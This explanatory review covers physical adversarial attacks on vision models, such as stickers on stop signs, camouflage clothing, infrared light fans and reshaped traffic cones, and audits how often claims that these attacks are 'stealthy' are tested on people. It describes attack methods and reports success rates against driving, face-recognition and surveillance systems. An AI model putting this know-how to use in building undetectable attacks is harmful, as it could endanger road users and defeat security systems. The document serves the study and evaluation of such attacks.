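# Measuring how noticeable and suspicious physical adversarial attacks look to people

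## What are physical adversarial artifacts, and why can people usually see them?

A physical adversarial artifact is a real object, print, texture or pattern of light that someone designs to make a computer vision model make mistakes. A well-known example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. A person still sees a stop sign, but an image classifier (a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list) returns "speed limit 45". Researchers have also made adversarial artifacts from T-shirts, eyeglass frames, car paint and projected light. They are mostly interested in security, because cameras and neural networks help steer cars, monitor buildings and check faces, and an attacker with no access to the software may still be able to change what the camera sees.

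Most of these artifacts are easy to see, and some are garish, although the field grew out of work on image changes too small for people to notice. Attacks rarely stay that subtle when they are made into physical objects, mostly because of optics, printing and arithmetic.

### Digital and physical adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) found that small but "intentionally worst-case" changes lead models to give wrong answers with high confidence. The attacker works out, pixel by pixel, which direction of change most increases the model's error, so these changes do far more harm than much larger random noise.

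The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture and the original, and the perturbation budget is the limit the attacker sets on its size. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ways to measure it: the number of pixels that change, the overall distance between the two pictures, or the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers usually write the last as ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 means that no value changes by more than 8. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept ε at 16 or below in an early study of printed images, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

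A digital attacker can edit the image file, but a physical attacker has to change the scene that someone else's camera will capture. This usually means altering part of a real surface instead of making a tiny change to every pixel. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) contrasts the "minimal and imperceptible" perturbation a digital attacker aims for with the pattern a physical attacker needs, which has to be printable and which people can perceive.

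### The main kinds

Many physical attacks change the object itself or something next to it. A patch is a self-contained printed picture. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and a classifier labeled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid their printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Stickers can also go on the object itself, as with the stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). Clothing carries a pattern on a moving person. In *AdvTiles* (2026), camouflage clothes hid their wearers from a person detector (a model that draws boxes around the people in a picture) in more than 90% of cases at most angles around the body, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

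A texture is the colour pattern over the whole surface of a three-dimensional object. Vehicle textures cover the entire car so that the attack works from many sides. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, treat this full coverage as a different threat from their own roof decal, a flat, removable patch. Face accessories cover a much smaller surface. The standard example is from 2016, when Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that fooled a face recognition system, as Eykholt and colleagues recount.

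Other attacks change the light that reaches the object instead of the object itself. *VIPA* (2026) uses a projector to throw a pattern onto the object, and *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) mentions earlier attacks with shadows, reflected sunlight and neon beams, which tend to depend on particular lighting. Attackers can also tamper with the camera. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly translucent sticker with small dots over the lens, and the classifier gave the label they wanted about half the time. Dots that close to the lens are blurred, so they look like faint smudges in the picture. This is one of the few cases where a physical effect makes the pattern harder to notice in the image, although people can still see the sticker if they look at the camera.

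### Attack success rate

Researchers measure all these attacks by attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model makes the error the attacker wants. The simplest version divides the successes by the number of altered images. Eykholt and colleagues used a stricter version, in which they photographed the clean and altered signs from the same distances and angles and counted only the views where the classifier read the clean sign correctly. This avoids counting mistakes the model would make anyway as successes. By this measure, their stickers succeeded in 100% of the laboratory views and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

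The attack success rate also depends on which errors count as success. On a right-turn sign, the same team got their chosen label in 11 of 15 views (73.33%). The classifier gave a different wrong label in the other four, so the rate would have been 100% if any mistake had counted.

A success rate also needs a control for comparison. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), adversarial clothes hid volunteers from a detector indoors 80.11% of the time, compared with 7.12% for ordinary clothes and 26.53% for clothes with a random pattern. Part of the effect therefore comes from wearing any odd pattern. Similarly, Shrestha and colleagues found that most of the raw success of vehicle decals against detectors came from having some object of that size on the roof, whatever its design.

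### Strength against looks

Attackers rarely draw these patterns by hand. They start from a blank or an existing picture and let an optimisation procedure adjust it step by step. The details differ, but most versions fit one form:

minimise over p:  E[ L_attack( f(x with p, seen under t), y* ) ] + λ · L_appearance(p)

Here p is the pattern, x is a scene, t is a viewing condition (a rotation, a distance, a brightness), f is the model and y* is the answer the attacker wants. E means an average over many scenes and viewing conditions. The attack term is small when the model confidently gives y* in most of them, so minimizing it favors patterns that keep working as the view changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging as "expectation over transformation", which has since become standard.

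The appearance term favours patterns that stay close to an acceptable reference. Athalye and colleagues used the original object as the reference and measured distance in a colour space that roughly follows human vision. Eykholt and colleagues penalised the overall size of the change and any colours a printer could not reproduce. They got the graffiti look separately, by confining the change to graffiti-shaped regions before optimisation began. The stealth weight λ sets how much the appearance term counts. At λ = 0, nothing in the formula discourages neon blotches. When λ is high, the pattern stays near its reference but may not fool the model.

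The formula's appearance term is computed from pixels and colours, and it stands in for a human judgement that the procedure never collects. A small appearance term therefore does not show that an artifact is "stealthy", a word that papers use for several different properties.

### Why the pattern stays visible

Printing and photographing an image can erase the faint changes that fool a classifier. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and fed the cropped photographs back to the classifier. For their simplest method, tested on 102 randomly chosen images per setting, the share of working attacks destroyed by this process rose as the changes got fainter, from 12.5% at ε = 16 to 33.3% at 8, 46.7% at 4 and 61.1% at 2. More refined attacks survived less often. One of them cut the classifier's accuracy to 1% on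 the image files at ε = 16, but accuracy on the photographs was 60%. The test conditions were easy, with indoor light and the phone pointing almost straight at the page.

In the same study, artificial changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of attacks for two of the three methods and under 20% for the third. Blur, noise and image compression destroyed up to 80–90% for the refined methods. Losing fine detail therefore seems to defeat a faint perturbation more than changes in light do, at least on a flat sheet of paper. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* that imaging by the sensor filters out small perturbations, so attackers make theirs large enough for the eye to see and then look for ways to disguise them.

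Distance removes more detail. Shrestha and colleagues calculated this effect for a two-metre-wide decal under a drone camera. Their pattern was 256 points across, but at the height they considered, one image pixel covered 5.6 cm of roof, so each pixel spanned about seven points and averaged them together. Only coarse shapes reach the model from that height, and anyone standing beside the vehicle can see them.

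Printing also introduces colour errors. A printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors in their 3D-printed objects that varied from one print to the next. They overcame the errors by optimising for a range of possible colours, and predicted that more accurate printing would have let them use a smaller perturbation. Restricting a pattern to printable colours does not always weaken the attack. When Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could produce and used only those, simulated attacks got stronger against some models and weaker against others.

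An attack confined to a small area also tends to need larger changes to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behavior of neural networks. In a purely linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so tiny changes to each pixel, all in the harmful direction, add up to a big shift over hundreds of thousands of values. Suppose changing every pixel by 4 steps out of 255 is enough. A patch that covers 5% of the picture has a twentieth of the pixels, so if all pixels carry similar weight, each has to change by 80 steps. Real networks are not linear and some regions count for more than others, so this is only a rough guide.

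When Eykholt and colleagues covered a whole stop sign with a printed poster, a subtle change was enough for 100% success both in the laboratory and from a car. By contrast, their stickers covered a small part of the sign and were solid black and white.

A February 2026 study shows the same pressure on an attacker who wants to stay in disguise. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues altered a picture of a red camellia so that a self-driving system in a simulator would take it for a stop sign, using an appearance term to keep it looking like a flower. The picture stopped the car when it was as large as a real stop sign. On one pedestrian's T-shirt, it was too small and failed in all ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of the flower and walked along with the car, they stopped it in up to half of the runs.

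Finally, the pattern has to work from many views at once. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation. For flat images under modest rotation, scaling and noise, the average change was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel in their colour measure, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.4% of the time. For simulated three-dimensional objects that could face any way, the change was about a hundred times as large, and the success rate was only 83.4%. The two sets used different pictures and settings of λ, so the ratio is only approximate, but the direction of the difference is clear enough. Athalye and colleagues also printed a turtle, which the classifier called a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

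In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real scenes as three-dimensional models and tested fixed patches from thousands of positions. Patches that worked from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range around it. The usual shortcut of pasting a distorted patch into a flat photograph predicted high success at close, slanting views where the real patch almost never worked.

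Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) report an exception in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, where they put the actual printer and camera inside the optimisation. At each step they printed the current images, photographed them, and used the model's response to the photographs to choose the next change. At ε = 4, the classifier got none of six printed attack images right, compared with five of six clean prints and three of six for an ordinary digital attack of the same strength. They also made a faint patch, at ε = 8, that cut an object detector's average precision (a standard accuracy score) from 43.29% to 4.22%, but only in a driving simulator.

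The test used only six images on a sheet of paper, and software straightened each photograph before it was classified. Xu and colleagues leave robustness to changing surroundings for later work. Still, faint changes can evidently survive being printed and photographed when the attacker can practise with the same printer and camera and the view hardly changes. An artifact in the street usually has to work on a camera its maker has never handled, wherever that camera is, and so far that has mostly meant using a pattern people can see.

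## What does "stealthy" mean, and how often is the claim tested?

Researchers who call a visible pattern stealthy must mean something other than invisible. They use "stealthy", "natural", "inconspicuous" and "imperceptible" more or less interchangeably, although the words describe different properties and an artifact can easily have one without the others. This matters because a test of one property is often weak evidence about another, and because the confusion makes it harder to see how rarely anyone tests at all.

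### Five separate questions

"Stealth" is an umbrella word for four properties. A change is imperceptible if an observer cannot tell the altered object from the unaltered one. An artifact is inconspicuous if anyone who looks can see it but it does not draw attention. It is natural-looking if people who see it take it for something that could ordinarily be there, and unsuspicious if they do not take it for deliberate tampering, even if they find it odd.

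Suspicion also may not lead to action. Someone who finds a road sign strange might walk on, report it or peel the sticker off. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* that looks matter because people can easily spot a conspicuous attack and remove it. But a rating of a picture does not show whether anyone would remove it.

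| Question about the observer | Answer that suits the attacker | How one could check |
|---|---|---|
| Can they tell that anything has changed? | No: imperceptible | Show altered and unaltered versions and see whether people beat guessing |
| Does it draw their eye? | No: inconspicuous | Give people something else to do in the scene, then track their gaze or ask what they saw |
| Does it look as if it could ordinarily be there? | Yes: natural-looking | Ask people what it is, or have them rate it next to ordinary objects |
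| Do they think someone has tampered with it? | No: unsuspicious | Ask what they make of it, without hinting at an attack |
| Do they act? | No | Watch what they do |

An imperceptible change generally makes a sign no more noticeable or suspicious, since someone who cannot tell the altered sign from a clean one has no new reason to stare at it or report it. When people can see the change, noticeability and suspicion can vary separately. A fire engine is easy to notice but looks ordinary. An odd scrap of tape low on a lamp post may look out of place, but few people will ever look at it.

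The properties do tend to go together. Li and colleagues tracked the gaze of 126 people as they looked at simulated pictures of cars, and people rated the attacks as less natural when their gaze settled more on the car. One of the attacks, DAS, was designed to escape human attention, but people's gaze on it did not differ detectably from their gaze on the other attacks (p = 0.967 on average). The study is a weak test of what catches the eye in a street, because participants had 2.5 seconds to look at a picture they were about to rate, but it does show that an attack designed to be inconspicuous may not be.

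### Cases where the properties come apart

*Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of wrapped car that are both conspicuous, though only the first is suspicious. Carmakers cover prototypes in dizzying patterns to hide their design on public roads, and these wraps attract attention and make it obvious that someone is hiding something. An *itasha*, a car covered in anime characters, also attracts attention, but people see it as art. The study didn't test this comparison, since its 20 volunteers judged attack patterns rather than anime cars, but it is convincing.

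Xie and colleagues draw this distinction but do not keep to it. They describe the goal for their own car camouflage as natural, unobtrusive, unnoticed and imperceptible, but they measure a single naturalness score. They wrote worked examples to show an AI model how to score pictures, and gave the volunteers a similar questionnaire. In the examples, a bus in plain purple paint gets 10 and a car with a colourful pattern gets 0. An anime car would presumably score low, although they say it raises no suspicion.

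A traffic cone is a clearer case, because cones are meant to be seen. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues altered the shape of objects such as cones so that a self-driving system fails to detect them, even when it combines cameras with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers). In simulation, the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The word "invisible" in the title refers to the sensors. People can still see the cone, but it has "a slightly worn or broken look", which is common on roads. The claim is that the cone looks natural, and Cao and colleagues tested it in a user study from the driver's point of view.

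A human driver who suspects nothing will still steer around the cone, as people normally do. The attack therefore works on a self-driving car, but an attentive person at the wheel could defeat it without noticing anything wrong.

Whether an infrared attack is stealthy depends on whether one considers the light or the device that emits it. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues placed a spinning fan of near-infrared lights in front of traffic signs. Human vision stops at about 760 nanometres, while typical camera sensors respond up to about 1,000. A camera without an infrared filter therefore records a bright magenta shape where a passer-by sees no light. With a 30 cm fan in front of a stop sign, one of the two main classifiers misread at least 99.7% of video frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres.

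The light is imperceptible, but the fan is a physical object hanging in front of a sign. Kühr and colleagues argue that the blades look transparent because the eye cannot follow them, and they include photographs as evidence. In their tests, classifiers labeled the signs correctly when the fan was spinning with its lights off. This shows that the fan itself has little effect on classifiers, but people may react differently. The team tested 12 models, several fan sizes and night-time conditions, but no human observers.

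Kühr and colleagues also use the word "stealth" very broadly. They apply it to the invisible light, the blurred blades, the smaller fans and the speed with which an attacker could install and remove the device. They also write that the attack avoids suspicion because the attacker need not stay nearby. Quick installation and the attacker's absence concern the attacker's conduct, and both would be just as possible with a garish poster.

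Stealth can also change over time. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) discusses clothing with heat-activated patterns, which can look harmless most of the time and take effect only when the wearer chooses. A rating based on a single photograph of such clothing covers only its active or inactive state, not both.

How suspicious a patch looks also depends on its surroundings. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Outline of Deception* that a patch can look natural on its own but wrong on a traffic sign. Eykholt and colleagues made a similar judgement in 2017, when they moved from road signs to a microwave and a coffee mug. This time they chose a sticker over a full printed poster because an entirely new surface "may raise suspicions".

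### The vandalism defence

Eykholt and colleagues described the black and white stickers on their stop sign as "visible, but inconspicuous". The pattern imitates graffiti, which they called "commonplace vandalism on the street that most humans expect and ignore", and they said the attack would "hide in the human psyche". They warned that such patterns on real signs could have severe consequences for self-driving cars "without arousing suspicion in human operators".

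The argument is that road signs often carry graffiti, that people pay no attention to it and suspect nothing, and that the stickers look enough like graffiti to get the same reaction. Eykholt and colleagues support the first claim with a photograph of a real defaced stop sign. The other two are plausible, but the team did not test them, because their experiments measured only what the classifiers did.

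The last step is also the most doubtful for the design that worked best. The team made two sticker designs for the stop sign. One formed the words LOVE and HATE, as real graffiti might, and fooled the classifier in 66.67% of the laboratory views. The other, which became famous, was the set of abstract blocks that fooled it in every laboratory view. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that the lettered design scored lower because some of its regions were misaligned, so its score may be weak evidence about lettering in general. Still, the defence fits the lettered design better than the blocks.

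Another difficulty is that vandalism is also deliberate tampering. An observer who takes the stickers for graffiti still knows that someone has defaced the sign, but not the real reason. The resemblance to graffiti therefore supports calling the stickers "natural-looking", since such marks do appear on signs, more than it supports calling them "unsuspicious". It offers even less protection against action, because a road authority that mistakes the stickers for graffiti still has a good reason to clean the sign. Ji and colleagues make the related point that, when an attack has to be installed beforehand, anything covering part of a traffic sign is unlikely to escape road users' notice for long.

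Later authors treated this design intention as a fact about how people react. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a follow-up, introduces stickers that "humans would ignore as being inconspicuous". The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the stop-sign pattern as "visible but inconspicuous to human observers" because it looks like graffiti. Kühr and colleagues (2026) mark the same attack as not stealthy in a comparison table, but they also report no test with people.

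### The 48-paper audit

Li and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks to find out how common such untested claims were. By their count, 20 of the papers (42%) stressed that the attack was natural or stealthy. Of those 20, they found that 11 had no experiment to back this up and 5 had tested it on people.

The paper-by-paper list is in a separate document, *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness* by Li, Zhang and colleagues. A count of its rows gives a somewhat worse picture:

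| Year of paper | Rows | Claim to be natural or stealthy | Tested on people | Computed scores only | No evaluation listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2020–2022 | 27 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 49 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 14 |

14 of the 20 claims have nothing in the evaluation column, but the main text counts 11 such claims. The list also has 49 rows instead of 48, and two attacks, ShapeShifter and D2P, each appear twice with different references. Neither attack comes with a claim about its looks, so the duplicates do not affect the count of 20.

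Li and colleagues write that the share of papers claiming natural or stealthy attacks rose rapidly, from 21% before 2020 to 50% afterward, but their arithmetic is wrong. In their table, the share is 7 of 22 (32%) before 2020 and 13 of 27 (48%) afterward. It probably did rise, but by less than they reported, and with so few papers the change could easily be chance.

The main finding survives all of this. On either count, more than half of the claims had no supporting experiment, and only a quarter had any test on people. The tests themselves were also narrower than the word "stealthy" suggests. For an attack called MeshAdv, participants had to say whether the object belonged to its true class or to the class the attacker wanted. This checks that people are not fooled along with the model, and it would be possible to pass with a fluorescent car. The other four studies asked about naturalness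 in one form or another:

- AdvCam's participants chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".
- DAS's participants named the object and scored its naturalness from 1 to 10.
- Hu and colleagues had people rank patches by naturalness.
- TnTs' participants picked the most natural patch, and in a second study compared the patches with real images.

Going by these descriptions, only one of the five, TnTs, includes a comparison with real images, and none measured whether the attack drew attention or whether people suspected tampering. Li and colleagues make part of this criticism, noting that the five followed very different schemes and often ignored the gap between attacks and natural images.

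Li and colleagues took the papers in their audit from an existing survey and describe the exercise as a brief summary, not a contribution in its own right. Their list therefore misses some work, including the traffic cone of Cao and colleagues, whose stealth claim came with a user study. One team sorted the papers, using a single "Natural?" column for both kinds of claim. The team also had some interest in the result, because it was introducing a set of human ratings and an automatic scoring method as the remedy. These limits make the exact share unreliable, but they would not plausibly turn 5 in 20 into a majority.

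### What stands in for a test

Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) make a typical untested claim of stealth in *Adversarial Sticker*. They used ordinary colourful stickers rather than printing a new pattern, and searched for the position and angle on a person's face that would fool a face recognition system. In their best physical test, the attack worked in 98.46% of video frames. Their evidence for stealth is pictures of stickers on a face and on a traffic sign, and the remark that people often see such things in daily life. They conclude that the attack "looks natural and stealthy" and is unlikely to arouse suspicion. Li and colleagues list the paper among those that claim stealth without evaluating it. The fact that stickers are common isn't enough to support the claim, because a guard at a passport gate might be suspicious of a sticker on an adult's face even though one on a child's cheek at a party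 is ordinary.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, reviews 40 papers from 2016 to 2024. It lists "real sticker" as the strategy the same sticker attack uses for *imperceptibility*, although a coloured sticker on a cheek is plainly visible. The survey uses the word broadly enough to include perturbations disguised as hats or masks.

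Wang and colleagues list an imperceptibility strategy for 18 of the 40 attacks and leave the entry blank for the rest. In 11 of the 18, the strategy includes a total variation term, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Minimising it smooths the pattern, which may well make it less noticeable, but a smooth patch can still be large, bright and placed on someone's forehead. Consistent with the earlier audit, they conclude that there is no widely accepted measure of physical imperceptibility, and that "most research omits quantitative assessment" or relies on subjective judgements with no common standard.

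The survey by Guesmi and colleagues and *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) both treat stealth largely as a matter of technique. The first catalogues 94 physical attacks and sets out to record each one's "stealthiness approaches", but not whether anyone checked the result on people. The second lists smaller changes, smaller areas, disguise and greater naturalness as ways to achieve stealth, and describes naturalness as making perturbations "more invisible". A disguise works because people see it and take it for something else, so calling it invisible confuses what a study would need to measure.

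Researchers also tend to describe a pattern by what its appearance term was meant to achieve. Ji and colleagues, for example, fit their patches to the edges of traffic signs and penalise mismatches in colour, texture and fine detail, which they describe as "ensuring minimal perceptibility to human vision".

Tests on digital images suggest that such descriptions can be badly wrong, even though imperceptibility should be easier to achieve there than on physical objects, since the changes don't have to survive a printer or a camera. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), 127 people rated how much they thought each picture had been altered. For two well-known attacks, SimBA and Square, more than half of them called the changes "very much visible", while a large portion did not detect another attack, ECLIPSE. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested attacks that have no limit on pixel changes and that earlier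 researchers had described as imperceptible. It collected more than 30,000 ratings and found that people could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones. It also found early signs that the attacks that fooled models most often were not the ones people found hardest to spot.

### Recent papers

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 audit across the whole field, and the handful of newer papers is too small to give a rate. They do show that some researchers still test stealth on people and others still don't. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) presents an attack that imitates natural damage to road signs. In its study, 32 people rated images in random order without knowing which method had produced each one. The attack scored close to real signs, a comparison that most earlier studies lacked. Xie and colleagues tested their attack with 20 volunteers. Kühr and colleagues made stealth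 a key requirement of their attack in June 2026 but did not test it on people.

*Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) found no suitable measure of naturalness, so it used two surveys of 30 people each. In one, participants scored five patterns out of 100. The stated aim was a pattern "not easily perceptible to the human eye", which is a different property from the one participants scored. The paper also reports that people were less likely to judge its patterns as malicious, which comes closer to measuring suspicion than most of the work above.

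Dela Cruz and colleagues' 2026 survey of attacks on surveillance systems still describes evaluation protocols as uneven. They want researchers to report "carrier realism", or how plausible it is that someone would wear or carry the object, because a large printed patch and an ordinary-looking garment imply different threats. An attack designer could do this by describing the object carefully, but finding out whether a guard or passer-by would agree with the description requires a study with human participants.

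## What do people say when they are shown pictures of these attacks?

Most researchers who test stealth on people show participants images on a screen and ask a question or two about each one. This is inexpensive and lets people judge several attacks under the same conditions, but the results depend on the question asked.

A score also means little without an unaltered object as a control, because even ordinary objects don't get perfect scores. In one study, about 40% of participants rejected an ordinary traffic cone, and in another, a tenth of participants did not see a stop sign in a picture of a real one. An attack that scores 60% could therefore look normal or plainly odd, depending on how an unaltered object scores in the same test.

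### "Natural and realistic?"

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced AdvCam, an attack that copies the colours and textures of a reference picture onto part of an object. To see how it looked to people, they took 150 photographs of things like backpacks and mailboxes and tried to make a classifier mislabel each one in three ways. The first was AdvCam with another photo from the same category as the reference, so that a backpack took on the look of another backpack. The second was a loud circular patch of the "toaster" kind, and the third was faint digital noise that changed no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255. They dropped the attacks that failed, which left 122 AdvCam pictures, 101 with patches and 132 with noise.

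The researchers then recruited 130 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw the pictures one at a time in random order and called each either "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". They made 1,953 choices, about 15 each. They called the patch pictures natural 19.0% of the time, the noise pictures 77.3% and the AdvCam pictures 80.7%.

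The patch clearly did worst. The gap between AdvCam and the noise is only 3.4 points, and each share has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as the noise, which is fair for these pictures. But they describe showing participants only altered pictures. Without scores for the original photos, we can't tell whether an unaltered photo would have scored about 80.7% or much higher.

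Faint noise is also a poor baseline for judging physical attacks. In separate tests with printed patterns, the same team had to make the noise eight times as strong before it worked on one target, and on a sports jersey it failed at every strength they tried. Printed AdvCam patterns worked in both cases, and the team judged them much better hidden than the strong noise. The 130 participants did not assess this, because they rated only digital images.

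Other teams make patches look natural by starting with a program that generates pictures of ordinary things. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from real photos to make realistic new ones, and searched its output for images that also fool a detector. They report that in several surveys people found these patches more natural than those of rival methods.

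According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), Sharif and colleagues later argued that their 2016 adversarial eyeglass frames were conspicuous, and trained a generator on many pictures of real frames to make a less noticeable pattern. TnT, an attack whose study participants compared its patches with real images, uses a generator trained on flowers. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes the TnT patches as resembling flowers and "thus being less attention grabbing", but a patch that looks like an ordinary object can still catch the eye.

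Three studies from 2023 asked people to judge patches of this kind:

- In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), participants first saw several examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch. They then voted on patches from older methods, a new one made with a diffusion model (a more recent type of image generator), and real images. The share of "natural" votes ran from 0.01% for the worst patch to 69.29% for the best, with 99.99% for the real image.
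- In *AdvART* (2023), 20 people aged 19 to 59, none of whom knew the subject, gave the new patch an average score of 94.45%. NAP, an older patch that was also meant to look natural, got 47.75%.
- In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), 40 people rated nine patches, three from each of three methods, from 1 to 7. The instructions explained naturalness as how authentic the image appears.

The figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. A share of 0.01% would take several thousand votes on a single image, so either the survey was very large or the scores are not plain shares. Showing people examples first helps them use a word in the same way, but it also teaches them which answer the researchers expect. *Patch of Invisibility* rescaled its ratings to run from 0 to 100, and one patch got exactly 0 and another exactly 100. Unless all 40 people gave identical extreme ratings, this probably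 means that the worst and best patches in the set were assigned 0 and 100. A score of 100 would then mean only "the most natural of these nine". Scores also varied greatly within a method. For at least one of the three methods, the best and worst patches were 75 points or more apart, so the result of a study that shows one patch per method may depend on which patch it happened to use.

All three studies had people judge the patch as a standalone picture, not as it would look in place. For example, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) note in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* that a patch like a dog's head looks natural on the front of a T-shirt but weird when it covers the whole shirt. That is a problem for attackers, because a patch on the chest works only when the camera faces the wearer.

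### Ratings beside ordinary things

Hu and colleagues designed an all-over pattern that imitates digital camouflage, which is made of small rectangles, because people commonly wear it. They printed the pattern on fabric and had it made into T-shirts and trousers. People rated the clothes 4.89 on average on a seven-point scale of naturalness, well above other adversarial clothes. Two ordinary textures got 6.08 and 5.05.

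The team describes its adversarial clothes as close to everyday ones. That is true compared with the second ordinary texture, which scored only 0.16 points higher, but the first scored 1.19 points higher. Since the two ordinary textures differ by a full point, whether an attack looks "close to normal" depends on which one is the control. A study with only one control would have given a clearer but less reliable answer.

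For road signs, *Adversarial Wear and Tear* has the clearest ratings. Its attack, AdvWT, imitates damage such as cracks, rust, dirt and peeling paint. The 32 participants, aged 23 to 35, rated ten groups of pictures, each with a real sign and three attacks, from 1 ("highly unrealistic") to 5 ("highly realistic"), with no time limit. Seventeen of them had a background in computer vision.

| Picture | Average rating | Standard deviation |
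|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 | 1.13 |
| AdvWT (imitation damage) | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| AdvLaser (laser beam) | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| AdvShadow (cast shadow) | 1.66 | 1.03 |

AdvWT did far better than the two attacks with light and came within half a point of the real signs, which the researchers say it closely matches. Their statistical test shows only that people did not rate all four kinds of picture alike, which is unsurprising given the shadow's score of 1.66. It doesn't show whether the half-point gap is real. AdvWT also imitates damaged signs, so the best control is a sign with genuine damage. If the real signs in the study were in good condition, people may have rated AdvWT lower because it looked old, as it is meant to.

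The low scores for lasers and shadows contrast with the same paper's review of earlier work, which calls attacks with light "highly stealthy". These attacks may be stealthy in that the attacker leaves nothing on the sign, but participants found the pictures unrealistic. The AdvWT team produced the pictures of rival attacks itself, though, and a simulated shadow may look worse than one that falls on a real sign. Participants also saw AdvWT only in generated images, although the team printed and photographed a speed limit sign to test the classifier.

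### "Likely to appear in daily life?"

Asking whether a picture looks realistic invites people to judge the quality of the image. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead asked about what the picture shows. Their attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to design patterns that cars mistake for road signs but people do not. An attacker might disguise a pattern as an advertisement, street art or the print on a T-shirt. When the team drove two commercial cars past the patterns, the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

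This kind of attack must not look like a sign to people, since it would then simply be a fake sign, and it must not look out of place. So 121 participants judged whether each picture contained a real sign of the given type and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. The team chose the second wording to avoid hinting that something might be adversarial or malicious. Few other studies take this precaution, and asking about daily life comes closer to measuring suspicion than asking whether an image looks "natural".

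| Picture | Saw a real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Real stop sign | 90% | not reported |
| NDD (earlier text-to-image attack) | 26% | 18% |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| SIB (earlier pixel-by-pixel attack) | 21% | 12% |
| FTE (earlier pixel-by-pixel attack) | not reported | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

DiffSign did best among the attacks that people mostly did not take for signs. Ma and colleagues credit elements such as pandas, which make the pattern look like artwork. Still, only 41% of participants thought they would come across such an image. It is hard to judge how bad this is for the attacker, because the study doesn't report how many would say the same of a real stop sign or, better, an ordinary poster or mural. The closest comparison in the results is NDD with the word "STOP", at 63%, but that picture looked ordinary mostly because people took it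 for a stop sign.

In a second experiment, the team generated stop signs with one feature missing and asked 100 people whether they recognised a stop sign. Of these people, 35% did when the usual shape was missing, 28% when the colour was missing, and 19% when the word was missing, although detectors still identified a stop sign in 82% of the images without the word. When the prompt left out all the features, 16% of people still recognised a stop sign, perhaps because the question suggested it. DiffSign's 21% is not far above this 16%.

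### "Is this a valid traffic cone?"

The researchers who altered the shape of traffic cones so that a self-driving car would run into them also asked people what they were looking at. They had the best controls of any of these teams. They claimed that the altered cone looks like a slightly broken one, so they compared it with a normal cone and two cones with ordinary damage. They drew each of the four cones into two photographs taken from a car, with the cone nearby in one and far away in the other. All 105 participants had driving experience.

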